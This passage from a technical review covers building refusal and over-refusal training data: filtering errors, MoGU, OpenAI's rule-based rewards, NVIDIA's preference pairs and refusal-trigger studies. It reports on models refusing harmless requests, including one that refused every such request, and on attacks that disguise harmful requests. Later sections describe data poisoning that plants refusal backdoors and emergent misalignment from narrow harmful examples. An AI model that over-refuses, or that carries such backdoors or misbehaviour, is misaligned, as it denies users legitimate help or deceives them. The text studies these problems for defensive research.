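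An accepted refusal may actually be an answer, though. Suppose the model answers a request every time, and the filter wrongly accepts each answer as a refusal 20% of the time. If the errors are independent, four attempts give a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) that a wrong item gets through. Retrying therefore concentrates the filter's mistakes on the hardest requests, so a developer should separately check the items that took several attempts.

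The second remedy takes a neutral refusal from another request, such as "I can't help with that", and attaches it to the request that failed. This takes almost no effort because such a refusal fits nearly any request. It works only for refusals, since a helpful answer about basil can't be reused for a question on another topic.

For harmless requests that look harmful, the label on the request can be wrong too. If a supposedly harmless request is actually harmful, a perfectly good answer to it ends up in the wrong cell of the table of requests and responses. López-Ávila and colleagues therefore filtered in two stages:

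| Stage | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Generated requests | | 12,175 |
| WildGuard checks that the request is harmless | 157 | 12,018 |
| WildGuard checks that the response isn't a refusal | 63 | 11,955 |

Checking the request first also saves the cost of writing responses to requests that the developer can't use.

The first stage removed about 6% of the requests that used satire or asked for statistics, but less than 1% of those that relied on a word with two meanings. Some of the rejected requests may have been harmless ones that WildGuard wrongly flagged, and those would have been especially useful for teaching another model not to over-refuse. WildGuard's categories also weren't designed for political persuasion. The researchers also used WildGuard to measure refusals in the trained model, so an error it made in both places wouldn't show up in their refusal rates.

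### Stock phrasing and human review

A filter also changes the style of the data. If a developer had used the phrase list from *A Blind Spot in Alignment* to select refusals, all 53 that passed would have contained a listed phrase, although 44% of the original refusals had none. The filter would have removed every indirect or unusual refusal, and uniform refusals can harm the model trained on them. The neutral refusals that López-Ávila and colleagues reused have the same bias, because each had to contain a recognisable refusal cue and share few words with its original request. The limit on shared words rules out refusals that name the subject.

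One way to limit this is to use the phrase list only for sorting. Responses that match can get a light check, and those that don't can go to a judge model instead of being discarded.

Human reviewers can measure what the filter does by reading a random sample. A sample of 500 items with 95% agreement, like the one for WildGuard's labels, gives a margin of error of about two percentage points. The sample should include rejected items, because reviewers who read only accepted ones can't tell whether the filter is discarding unusual refusals. Rao and colleagues also inspected every item in their test set on which GPT-4 disagreed with the human label, since errors are likely there. They spent $4,305 on annotators for the whole project.

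Human labels aren't fully reliable either. The two annotators in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* agreed on 90.5% of responses before they discussed the rest, and those in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* agreed with one another on 89.7–95.3%. Many of the disputed responses partly complied, and adding annotators won't settle whether partial compliance counts as refusal. The developer has to define this in the written instructions, preferably before generating the data, so that the demonstrations, the filter and the annotators all use the same definition.

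## Training models on the generated answers

Du and colleagues, OpenAI and NVIDIA all used undesired responses in training. For MoGU, Du and colleagues trained copies of a model to imitate them. OpenAI and NVIDIA instead used them as the worse responses in comparisons, so that training on the reward would lead the finished model to avoid them.

### MoGU's two copies

Du and colleagues train MoGU's refusing and answering copies with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. The copies are therefore one model with two sets of added matrices, which change the output of the attention step in every layer.

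For one harmless request, the refusing copy's loss is

L = CE(refusal) / CE(helpful answer)

where CE, the cross-entropy, is the average of −log π over the tokens of a response. Take the request about storing basil, with invented numbers:

| | CE of the refusal | CE of the helpful answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 (typical token probability 5%) | 1.0 (37%) | 3.0 |
| After training | 0.5 (61%) | 2.0 (14%) | 0.25 |

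The division also shifts the emphasis between the two responses during training. Lowering the refusal's cross-entropy reduces the loss at a rate of 1/CE(answer), and raising the answer's reduces it at a rate of CE(refusal)/CE(answer)². Before training, these rates are 1 and 3, so the loss falls faster when the helpful answer becomes less likely. After training, they are 0.5 and 0.125, so it falls faster when the refusal becomes more likely. The answering copy uses the same loss on harmful requests, with the two responses swapped.

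To test whether the second response in this loss helped, Du and colleagues used the ordinary fine-tuning loss instead. Vicuna's average failure rate over seven sets of harmful requests rose from 2.36% to 9.64%, and Llama 2's from 0.29% to 1.50%, while Falcon's fell slightly. They repeated the test on five models for MoGUv2. This time Falcon's failure rate rose most, from 6.56% to 16.74%, and the rates for Llama 2 and Mistral fell slightly. The second response seems to help some models, but not reliably.

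### The router and the first five tokens

The router consists of two small networks in each layer, one for each copy. Both process the layer's activations and produce a weight between 0 and 1 for every token. The layer's output is then

o = w₁ · o_answering + w₂ · o_refusing

Each copy is the original model plus an add-on, so this is the same as

o = (w₁ + w₂) · o_original + w₁ · Δ_answering + w₂ · Δ_refusing

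where Δ is the add-on's contribution. With weights of 1 and 0, the layer works exactly like the answering copy. If both weights were high or both were low, the original output would be scaled up or down, which could disrupt the layers that follow.

The researchers train the router on the desired responses and freeze everything else. Its loss is the ordinary fine-tuning loss plus twice a penalty on the weights. For a harmless request, the penalty for each token is |1 − w₁| + |w₂|, so weights of 0.9 and 0.2 give a penalty of 0.3. For a harmful request, the penalty is |w₁| + |1 − w₂|, so the same weights give 1.7.

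This penalty mattered much more than the ratio in the copies' loss. Without the penalty, Vicuna's average failure rate was 33.36%, not far below the original model's 39%. A router trained only to reproduce the right responses apparently doesn't learn to separate the two kinds of request well enough.

Du and colleagues limit the mixture to the first five tokens because the opening largely determines whether a response is harmless, and because running the extra parts takes time. The limit also keeps the two extreme copies from degrading the rest of an ordinary answer. But after five tokens, MoGU relies on the original model to finish a refusal that model might not have started.

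### What MoGU changed

The main test used harmful requests disguised in five ways to get past a model's safety training. An attack counts as successful if the response contains no phrase from a list of safe expressions, so a confused response also counts as a successful attack.

| Model | Attack success: original | Attack success: ordinary fine-tuning on the same data | Attack success: MoGU | Harmless requests met with a refusal phrase: original → MoGU |
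|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.80% | 3.60% | 0.50% | 14.00% → 16.50% |
| Vicuna 7B | 46.60% | 35.40% | 3.20% | 3.63% → 2.05% (probably a misprint) |
| Falcon 7B | 70.60% | 21.20% | 11.00% | 3.13% → 4.88% |

For Llama 2, the increase means that refusal phrases appeared in answers to 20 more of the 800 harmless requests. Its usability score, which GPT-4 assigned on a scale from 1 to 5, stayed at 3.87. In-context defence had raised the same model's share of answers with refusal phrases to 92.25%.

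The figure of 2.05% for Vicuna's use of refusal phrases is probably wrong. Its usability score fell from 3.89 to 3.68, which is odd if it used refusal phrases less often than before. Also, 2.05% of 800 responses is 16.4, whereas 20.50% is exactly 164. When Du and colleagues evaluated the original MoGU again for the follow-up, they found refusal phrases in 22.88% of Vicuna's responses to harmless requests. MoGU seems to have made Vicuna much safer, but also made it refuse perhaps a fifth of harmless requests.

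MoGU had no advantage over ordinary fine-tuning on undisguised harmful requests. Averaged over the three models and two test sets, MoGU failed to give a recognisably safe response to 3.15% of requests, compared with 1.86% for ordinary fine-tuning. Almost all of MoGU's failures came from the Falcon model. MoGU's advantage is that it generalises better to disguised requests, which were absent from the training data.

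MoGU didn't help every model equally on plain harmful requests. Dolphin still failed on most of the second test set. Baichuan2, which has a different architecture, responded safely to all 200 requests in that set before MoGU but failed on 15 afterwards, although its failure rate on AdvBench fell from 8.64% to 0.91%. Du and colleagues don't discuss the increase in failures. It may have happened because the router gave too much weight to the answering copy on unfamiliar requests, and that copy is more likely to comply than the original model.

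### MoGUv2 on newer models

For MoGUv2, Du and colleagues put routers only in the later half of the layers, where a simple classifier could most easily distinguish harmful from harmless requests. They also let two more parts of the attention step adapt while the router trains. For Llama 2, this design cuts the added parameters from 273 million to 141 million.

The biggest improvement is in over-refusal. The table gives the share of harmless requests met with a refusal phrase.

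| Model | Original | MoGU | MoGUv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 5.75% | 22.88% | 6.75% |
| Qwen2 7B | 6.13% | 31.00% | 10.50% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.50% | 2.75% | 4.25% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 4.88% | 17.50% | 11.75% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.38% | 14.75% | 13.63% |

The safety gain varies by model. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, MoGUv2 lowered Mistral's average score by 1.38 points with almost no increase in refusals. For Phi-3.5-mini, it quadrupled refusals and lowered the score by only 0.28. The researchers describe Phi-3.5-mini's usability as preserved because its usability score barely changed. But that score averages five qualities over all 800 responses, so it may not reflect refusals well.

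With a small DeepSeek R1 reasoning model, the original MoGU reduced accuracy on math problems from 90.4% to 78.6%. MoGUv2 kept accuracy at 89.6% and lowered harmfulness by 1.31 points.

The strongest results are for models that had lost much of their safety training through later fine-tuning. Training Llama 2 on a reasoning task raised its accuracy from 41.6% to 66.0% but also raised attack success from 6.12% to 60.73%. Adding MoGUv2 brought attack success down to 7.27%, with accuracy at 65.2%. For Qwen2, it reduced attack success from 68.64% to 6.06% without lowering accuracy. All of these models are small and several generations old, so it is hard to know how the method would work on a large current model.

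### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

OpenAI's rule-based rewards date from 2024, before it trained GPT-5 with safe-completions. Mu and colleagues had found that people who rank responses need very detailed instructions, and that changing the instructions later can mean collecting the rankings again, so they put the instructions into the reward.

They first broke the desired behaviour into statements that are either true or false of a response, such as that it contains a short apology, judges the user, or includes disallowed content. For each kind of request, rules sort combinations of these statements into classes from ideal to unacceptable. A grader, which is itself a helpful-only model, estimates the probability φᵢ of each statement. The total reward for a response is

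R_total = R_helpful + Σᵢ wᵢφᵢ

where R_helpful is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, and the weights wᵢ determine how much each statement counts. Some of the φᵢ are probabilities of the classes rather than of single statements.

To set the weights, the researchers needed responses whose correct order they already knew. For about 6,700 requests, they used the helpful-only model's sets of four responses, such as an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with disallowed content. The grader, a moderation model and other filters checked whether each response had the intended traits, and the helpful-only model regenerated any that didn't.

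The prompts for these responses reused the descriptions from the rules, but it isn't clear whether they also contained demonstrations. Mu and colleagues don't include these prompts in their appendix, and they use the term "few-shot" only for the grader's prompts. Many of the descriptions include a short sample phrase, such as "I can't help with that", so the helpful-only model may have had phrases to imitate even if it saw no complete examples of a request and response.

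### Fitting the weights

The weights come from a hinge loss on every pair of responses with a known order:

loss = max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better))

The loss is zero once the better response scores at least one point higher than the other. Suppose a polite refusal of a harmful request has an R_helpful score of 1.0, and an answer with disallowed content scores 2.0 because it is more helpful. The refusal is the better response, so the loss is 1 + 2.0 − 1.0 = 2. If the fitted weight for the statement "contains disallowed content" is −2.5, and the grader assigns the statement a probability of 1, the answer's total falls to −0.5. The loss is then max(0, 1 − 0.5 − 1.0) = 0.

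The two flawed refusals let the fitting separate style from safety. Without them, the function could learn to score disallowed content low, but nothing in the data would teach it to score a plain refusal above an insulting one. The function has only about 20 weights for each kind of request. About 300 requests of each kind were enough to fit it, which takes a few minutes on a laptop.

A reward like this depends on how accurate its grader is. The table gives the average accuracy of four graders on 518 hand-labelled responses. The largest grader is comparable in size to GPT-4.

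| Grader | Training compute relative to the largest | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.001% | 43.78% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68.05% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 74.84% |
| Large | 100% | 93.63% |

Every question has a yes-or-no answer, so the smallest grader did worse than random guessing. The smaller graders often seem to have given nearly the same answer every time. On whether a response states an inability to comply, accuracy rose from 5.64% to 94.41%, fell to 29.07%, and then reached 98.29% with the largest grader.

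Weak graders were especially inaccurate on harmless requests. The smallest grader ranked an undesired response above the ideal one in 32.67% of comparisons on harmless requests, compared with 5.18% on requests that called for a short refusal. With the largest grader, both rates were below 2%. Models trained with larger graders also over-refused less.

### Results against human data

Mu and colleagues compared three large models. The first was trained only on helpfulness data, the second also on safety data that people had ranked, and the third on helpfulness data and rule-based rewards. Researchers on the team rated the responses without knowing which model had produced them.

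| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.64% | 98.13% | 95.8 |
| With human safety data | 100.00% | 84.70% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.27% | 97.01% | 97.1 |

F1 here is the harmonic mean of the two percentages. By this measure, rule-based rewards are only 1.3 points better than no safety training, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, so the difference could be chance. But the test had 283 harmless requests and only 70 that called for a short refusal. The gain is much clearer on 790 unsafe requests from real conversations, where the grader found no unsafe content in 69.34% of the helpfulness-only model's responses and 96.03% of those from the model with rule-based rewards.

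The ideal generated responses also served as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a medium-sized model on them without the rule-based reward raised the share of responses without unsafe content from 84.9% to 89.2%. The full method, which used both, raised it to 94.5%. Using the reward without the fine-tuning gave 95.8%, but the model then refused 11.2% of harmless requests instead of 6.3%. In this experiment, the reward produced most of the safety improvement, and the ideal responses mainly reduced over-refusal.

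### The model that refused everything

The human safety data in that comparison was a second attempt. The first model trained on human safety data refused every harmless request in the evaluation set, so it got a perfect score for safety.

Mu and colleagues traced the failure to the reward model's training data. Annotators had ranked four responses to each request. Their instructions called for diverse responses but didn't specify how many harmless requests should have a refusal among the four, and only a third did. Harmless requests and requests that warranted a short refusal were about equal in number, so the data had three highly ranked refusals for every low-ranked one. This safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, but that was enough to cause the failure.

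A simplified reward model shows why. Suppose it gives a refusal a bonus over a helpful answer of

bonus = a + b · h

where h is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. The developer wants a positive bonus for harmful requests and a negative one for harmless requests. If every pair in the data concerns a harmful request, only the sum a + b affects the loss. Training that starts from zero raises both numbers equally, so a bonus of 4 for harmful requests means that a and b are both 2. A refusal of the basil question then gets a bonus of 2, although no example ever favoured it. The model can't learn a penalty for over-refusal because no pair in its data would make the loss smaller if it had one.

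When a refusal of a harmless request is ranked lower in a pair, training on that pair lowers a and doesn't change b. In OpenAI's data, three pairs initially raised a for every one that lowered it. With equal numbers of each, the two effects on a cancel at first while b rises. As the model learns to rank the pairs with harmful requests correctly, their effect on a shrinks, and a becomes negative. A real reward model has far more than two parameters, but its training data are ambiguous in the same way.

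OpenAI's faulty reward model gave refusals of harmless requests almost the same average score as helpful answers. A model trained on those scores with reinforcement learning could learn to refuse harmless requests, since a short apology is easier to produce consistently than a good answer.

To repair the data, the researchers replaced one of the less-than-ideal responses to each harmless request with a refusal from a hand-made list of about 50. The corrected model still refused about 15% of harmless requests in the human evaluation. Combining the corrected reward model with rule-based rewards further reduced over-refusal, from 24.7% to 8.3% in medium-sized models, while the share of responses without unsafe content fell from 99.3% to 96.2%. The rule-based reward penalises refusals as the model produces them, even if they aren't in any dataset.

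### NVIDIA's preference pairs

The pairs that NVIDIA drew from five open models for Nemotron 3 Nano's reward model included over-refusals as the worse responses to harmless requests from the start. The reward model is itself a large reasoning model, and NVIDIA trained it by reinforcement learning with the reward

R = −10 · F − |P₁ − G₁| − |P₂ − G₂| − |P_r − G_r|

F is 1 if the output has the wrong format and 0 otherwise. P₁ and P₂ are the predicted helpfulness scores from 1 to 5, P_r is the predicted ranking from 1 to 6, and the G terms are the reference values. Suppose the reference scores are 5 for a soup recipe and 1 for an apology, and the reference ranking is 1, which means "the first response is far better". A reward model that predicts scores of 4 and 3 and a ranking of 3 gets −1 − 2 − 2 = −5, while a perfect prediction gets 0. Each pair also appears in reverse order, so that the reward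 model doesn't learn to favour a response because of its position.

During Nemotron's training, the model writes 16 responses to each request. Comparing every pair would take 120 comparisons, so NVIDIA arranged the responses in a ring and compared each one only with its two neighbours. An over-refusal among the 16 should get low scores in both comparisons, which makes the model less likely to over-refuse next time. If none of the 16 is an over-refusal, the reward model's training on over-refusals has no effect on that request.

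NVIDIA tested the reward model on general benchmarks and an internal validation set, but its main results for the finished Nemotron 3 Nano include no test of refusals. It did test a similar method for reducing calls to unavailable software tools. After 50 steps of DPO on preference pairs, such calls fell from 8.33% to 0.7% of responses on a science benchmark. Preference pairs can therefore suppress a narrow fault quickly, although the bad responses in that experiment were the model's own, not written to a template.

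Comparing Nemotron 3 Nano with *Nemotron 3 Super* wouldn't isolate the effect of over-refusal pairs either, because NVIDIA also added the explicit response policy to the newer model's training, along with a reasoning trace before the response that explains why a request may be unsafe.

### A measured effect of such pairs

The closest measurement from 2026 comes from a university paper, *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*. Lyu and Rahmani (2026) trained Gemma-4-12B with DPO on 465 pairs of responses written by Qwen3.5-9B. In most pairs, the better response was a helpful answer and the worse one was an unjustified refusal. In a smaller group, the better response was a justified refusal and the worse one was a harmful answer.

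The model was tested on OR-Bench, which has 1,319 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and 655 harmful requests. The results are averages over five training runs with different random seeds. The model was also trained on the same pairs with labels made in other ways.

| Labels | Pairs | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 45.19% | 86.11% |
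| Request classified once for both responses | 465 | 40.82% | 84.98% |
| Request classified separately with each response | 465 | 43.81% | 84.74% |
| Request classified once for both responses | 443 | 40.47% | 85.01% |
| Model judging each response directly | 443 | 45.58% | 84.76% |

With the first kind of label, the model refused about 58 fewer harmless requests and 7 fewer harmful ones. The gain is modest and over-refusal remained high, but the dataset had only 465 pairs.

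Over-refusal fell by different amounts depending on the labelling method. To decide whether a refusal is the worse response, the method has to decide whether the request was harmless. When a model classified the request separately with each response, it could call the same request harmless with one response and harmful with the other. Classifying each request only once reversed 65 of the 465 labels. Training on the revised labels reduced over-refusal by 4.37 points, compared with 1.38 points for the original labels. The direct judge disagreed on 93 of 443 pairs, and training on its labels produced no detectable fall.

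Each comparison used the same responses, so the prompts used to generate them can't explain the difference. Getting about one in seven labels wrong was enough to remove two-thirds of the benefit. For generated over-refusals, this suggests that checking whether the request is harmless is at least as important as checking whether the response is a refusal.

Lyu and Rahmani caution that their refusal detector matched patterns in the first 400 characters of each response, so an answer it did not flag may still have been unhelpful. They also tested only one model, and they designed the comparison with the direct judge after seeing the main results.

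### How much the demonstrations contributed

The results for MoGU, rule-based rewards and Lyu and Rahmani's pairs are mostly evidence about training. None of these experiments kept the training fixed and varied only the prompt that produced the responses, so we can't tell how much the demonstrations added.

MoGU comes closest to isolating the effect of the training method, because Du and colleagues also used ordinary fine-tuning to train the same models on their constructed data. Ordinary fine-tuning cut the average attack success rate on Falcon from 61.77% to 15.61%, although it also lowered the model's usability score from 3.33 to 2.44. The follow-up paper's conclusion that the data alone can't bring significant improvements is too strong for Falcon. MoGUv2 used fewer responses from a strong model than MoGU and still over-refused less on most models, but its routers and training also changed,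 so this doesn't prove that the missing responses were unnecessary.

OpenAI's fix suggests that the over-refusals used to train a reward model can be simple. About 50 handwritten sentences, each reused for dozens of requests, were enough to stop the model from refusing everything. More varied refusals might have reduced the remaining 15%, or the problem might have been elsewhere in the data.

The selection of training pairs can matter more than their quantity. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) found that DPO on 5,406 filtered pairs gave better results with Llama-3.1-8B than DPO on the larger preference dataset. Better safety training can still lead to heavy over-refusal. In the same work, a small Qwen model trained with DPO had an over-refusal rate of 69.2%. Fine-tuning it on harmless data lowered that rate to 32.4% but also reduced its accuracy on school mathematics from 62.5% to 36.5%.

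The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) comes closest to testing who should write the responses. The model's developers compared two sources of refusals to use as the better response in safety pairs. They used a collection written by people and the model they were training, with a system prompt that made it refuse. They chose the model's own refusals but give no figures for the comparison.

One possible reason is that DPO can lower its loss by learning the difference in style between the better and worse responses. In both cases the model itself wrote the worse response, so a better response written by a person differs from it in style as well as in whether it refuses. The decision to refuse is a larger part of the difference when the same model wrote both. Refusals that a strong model writes from a demonstration have the same weakness as human ones when the helpful answers come from another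 model. A developer can reduce this weakness by having the strong model write both responses, with demonstrations in the same style.

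## Unintended behaviour caused by the examples and the data

Fine-tuning a model on refusals of harmful requests can teach it to link refusal to words unrelated to the harm, because those words also appear in the requests and linking them to refusal can lower the training loss. Training on helpful answers to harmful requests can cause emergent misalignment, which is bad behaviour on unrelated topics.

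### How harmless words come to trigger refusals

Suppose a training example pairs a refusal with a request for help making a video of fake customer testimonials. The request is harmful because it is deceptive, but it also contains harmless phrases such as "can you help me" and "create a video". *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls these phrases refusal triggers if the model learns to refuse when it sees them.

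The researchers used few-shot prompting to isolate the triggers. Given demonstrations and a harmful request, GPT-4o listed the harmless events in the request and rewrote it to keep those events but remove the harmful purpose. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents legally. If GPT-4o declined to answer the rewritten request, the researchers ran the extraction again. They also had GPT-4o paraphrase each rewritten request more and more loosely.

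The researchers then fine-tuned an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which answers most harmful requests, with the loss

L = α Σ loss(refusal | harmful request) + (1 − α) Σ loss(helpful answer | harmless request)

At α = 1 the model learns from refusals alone, and at α = 0.2 most of the weight is on helpful answers. The table gives the share of harmless requests that the model refused.

| Harmless request | Before training | α = 1 | α = 0.2 |
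|---|---|---|---|
| Training request with the harm removed | 3.63% | 100.00% | 71.37% |
| Close paraphrase | 3.23% | 100.00% | 70.56% |
| Paraphrase that may drop one detail | 3.21% | 99.60% | 64.26% |
| Loose paraphrase | 2.01% | 96.39% | 45.38% |

When the training data included helpful answers, the model refused less often as the wording of requests moved away from that of the training requests. A model that had learned to recognise harmful intent would have answered all four kinds of request. The activations of a fine-tuned Llama 2 showed a similar pattern. The ordinary requests it refused were closer to the triggers than the ones it answered.

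If the triggers cause over-refusal, training on helpful answers to requests that contain them should reduce it. Xue and colleagues compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 general ones from Alpaca, again on the uncensored Llama 3.

| Test | Before training | 22,000 general examples | 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat requests refused | 5.00% | 57.22% | 21.11% |
| School mathematics problems refused | 0.00% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
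| Difficult OR-Bench requests refused | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
| SORRY-Bench requests not refused | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |

The matched examples did far better on every kind of harmless request but slightly reduced safety. The paper's results for this experiment do not show refusals falling below the starting level, although its text says they did. The comparison may also overstate the method's benefit, because the baseline is surprisingly weak. It refuses 96% of school mathematics after training on 22,000 helpful answers, whereas Zbib and colleagues got over-refusal down to 14–23% by mixing in helpful answers.

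A further test provides stronger evidence because every condition used the same source of examples. When looser paraphrases replaced the matched examples, refusals of ordinary chat requests rose from 21% to 55% and then 60%, while failures to refuse SORRY-Bench requests fell from 8% to about 4%. It therefore matters how closely the examples resemble the harmful training requests, and a developer can easily produce close examples from existing data.

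*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2025) provides a larger set of difficult harmless requests, including about 15,000 for training. One model wrote each request, another generated arguments about whether it was really unsafe, and the researchers kept a request only if at least one of a pool of models refused it. The training responses describe both a safe and an unsafe reading of the request, answer the safe one in detail, and end with a caution. Of the 29 models tested, some, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered fewer than half of the test requests, while DeepSeek-R1 answered 87.53%. These rates are much lower than a typical user would see, because the requests were selected for provoking refusals. A model that learns the response format too well might also discuss the dangers of a request that has none.

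### The opening apology

The wording of a refusal affects over-refusal too. *Refuse without Refusal* tests this with four base models, each fine-tuned on 1,024 helpful answers and 256 refusals of harmful requests. The researchers changed the form of the refusals but kept the requests the same. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Form of the refusals in the training data | Harmless XSTest requests answered | Harmful requests answered (MaliciousInstruct) |
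|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement, then reasons | 39% | 2% |
| Statement in the middle of the reasons | 58% | 3% |
| Reasons, then statement | 60% | 4% |
| Statement only | 48% | 2% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 6% |
| Reasons only, naming the requested act | 80% | 5% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44% | 4% |
| One of 15 different statements, then reasons | 55% | 2% |

Adding the polite prefix to the reasons reduced answers to harmless requests almost as much as adding an apology did, even though the prefix contains no refusal. A fixed opening seems to cause much of this reduction, regardless of its content. Using fifteen different statements recovered about half of the loss.

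If a prompt has a single demonstration and the refusals all copy its opening, a model trained on them is in the worst condition in the table. For refusals of harmful requests, a developer would do better with demonstrations that begin with the reason and name the act. However, Mistral-7B answered 8% of MaliciousInstruct requests with reasons that named the act, compared with 0% with the standard form.

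The researchers also tried to tie the refusal statement to individual words. For example, they added it only to refusals of requests that contained "shoot", while the other refusals gave only reasons. The model then answered 72% of harmless questions about shooting, compared with 88% when no refusal had a statement. When the statement was tied to "money", answers to money questions fell from 60% to 36%, but most of that fall had another cause, since they also fell to 42% when the statement was tied to any of the other four words. The remaining 6 points amount to three of the 50 money questions.

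Demonstrations in a prompt have a similar effect without any training. The researchers gave base models five demonstrations, three of ordinary help and two of refusals. Llama-3.1-8B answered 81% of the harmless XSTest requests when the refusals contained only reasons, and 52% when they also contained a refusal statement. Mistral-7B answered 72% and 49%. The form of the refusals in a prompt can therefore affect whether a model refuses the next request, even when the prompt also shows helpful answers.

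A habit of refusing in the first few words also makes a model less safe. Among Llama 3 8B's responses to 800 adversarial requests, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, found 478 refusals that began within the first five tokens and two that began later. A model with this habit has to refuse before it has written any of the answer, because it rarely stops once it has begun to comply.

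Their remedy, which they call decoupled refusal training (DeRTa), puts part of a harmful answer before the refusal. If q is the request, r the refusal and h a harmful answer, the loss for one example is

L = −log π(r | q, h₁ … hₖ) − Σₜ log π("sorry" | q, h₁ … hₜ₋₁)

The first term teaches the model to refuse after k tokens of the harmful answer, with k chosen at random. The second teaches it to switch to "sorry" at every position in that answer. Neither term makes the harmful tokens more probable, because they appear only as context.

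With Llama 3 70B, the average success rate of six attacks fell from 70.6% under ordinary safety training to 8.8%. Over-refusal on XSTest rose from 18.8% to 64.0%, evidently because the model had learned to apologise at any point. Adding 200 examples of borderline requests brought over-refusal back to 18.0%, while attack success rose only to 13.2%. However, the researchers took those 200 examples from XSTest and tested on the rest of it, so over-refusal may fall less on unfamiliar requests.

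### When negative examples end up among the good ones

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate every response in the data, including bad ones. If a developer generates a refusal of the basil question as the worse response in a preference pair, and a script later merges it into the supervised fine-tuning data without its label, the model learns to refuse questions about basil.

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) studies the same mistake as a form of sabotage. The researchers had GPT-3.5-turbo explain why it could not answer ordinary instructions. They stored each explanation with the original instruction and discarded the prompt that had produced it, as Du and colleagues' script does for MoGU. They then replaced between 1% and 10% of the answers in a set of 52,000 examples with these refusals.

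Models trained on the resulting data refused new harmless questions, such as how aeroplanes fly and which US state is the largest, and gave plausible reasons, such as having no access to current information. The effect was strongest in a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the middle of three sizes. All three models are small and old, so the rates may not carry over to current models, but the quantities are a useful warning. MoGU's 300 refusals of harmless requests would make up 1% of a dataset of 30,000.

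The researchers also compared the generated refusals with one fixed refusal sentence. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, so a high value can reveal text that doesn't belong. It was 3.90 for the original answers, 3.68 for the generated refusals and 8.32 for the fixed sentence. A measure of how closely a response relates to its request gave 0.62 for the original answers, 0.59 for the generated refusals and 0.04 for the fixed sentence. A filter for odd text would therefore catch the fixed sentence but pass the refusals a strong model wrote.

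Testing the finished model for fluency doesn't help much in detecting stray refusals in the training data. After training with 10% generated refusals, the largest model's responses were nearly as coherent as before. A refusal classifier would probably find them easily, but only if somebody runs it on the part of the dataset that should contain no refusals. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes a deliberate version of this problem, in which the model refuses only requests that contain a particular phrase. A general test of over-refusal could miss this behaviour.

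### Broad misbehaviour from narrow examples

Training on harmful answers can also cause misbehaviour outside the training task. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, when they fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. About 20% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers to a set of general questions were misaligned, and 65% were when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

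The insecure code deceived users, who had asked for working code and received a hidden flaw, whereas a helpful answer to a harmful request, such as a fraud scheme, gives the user what they asked for. When Betley and colleagues changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching, the trained models behaved well on the standard questions. Training a model to comply with harmful requests may therefore affect its other behaviour less than training it to deceive users, though helping with an obvious crime is harder to explain innocently than writing insecure code for a class.

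### Harmful demonstrations in a prompt

Harmful demonstrations could also affect a strong model that is shown them, if only while they stay in its prompt. Afonin and colleagues reported that narrow harmful examples in a prompt can cause broad misbehaviour, which they attributed to a conflict between safety and following the context. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how the presentation of the examples changes the effect.

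In one experiment, researchers put eight examples of reckless advice, either on finance or on extreme sports, into a prompt and then asked one of 64 general questions. They used ten sets of examples for each topic. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the answers, and human reviewers checked a sample. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers 30.6% of the time after the financial examples and 32.3% after the sports ones. When the same advice appeared as quoted documents, the rates were 0.6% and 0.8%.

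The misbehaviour reached unrelated topics. On 35 questions with no connection to money, danger, health or crime, the rates were still 28.6% and 31.4%. When asked about isolation after a move abroad, Gemini recommended cutting off the person's social support to force them to adapt.

Most other models did not behave this way. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller effect, with a difference of 10.9 points between demonstrations and documents for financial advice. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no effect. Several open Qwen and Mistral models mostly refused or became incoherent, even with 128 examples. In Gemini, the effect was largest with two to eight examples and weakened with more, as refusals increased.

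In a separate experiment with one set of financial examples, Liu and colleagues changed only the presentation.

| Presentation of the same harmful answers | Misaligned answers from Gemini |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Requests and answers, labelled as negative examples | 0.0% |
| Requests and answers, labelled as case reports | 0.8% |
| Quoted documents | 0.0% |

The format of alternating requests and answers is harmless by itself. The harm depends on whether the prompt presents the answers as behaviour to continue, and on what the answers contain. Harmless answers of the same length did not cause it, even with an explicit instruction to continue in the same way.

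Models tend to continue the pattern in a few-shot prompt, so harmful demonstrations are likely to make a susceptible model less trustworthy on anything else in that prompt. If a developer uses the same prompt to generate good answers to harmless requests, some of those answers may contain reckless advice. A refusal classifier would pass them because they aren't refusals, so they would stay in the dataset, and another model may learn from them. Using a separate prompt for each kind of response, as Du and colleagues did, avoids this.

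Labelling the demonstrations as negative examples removed the broad misbehaviour, but it may also make them useless as examples to imitate. Liu and colleagues did not measure whether Gemini would still write similar answers. The label is better suited to a prompt that asks a model to judge responses, where the examples show what to reject.

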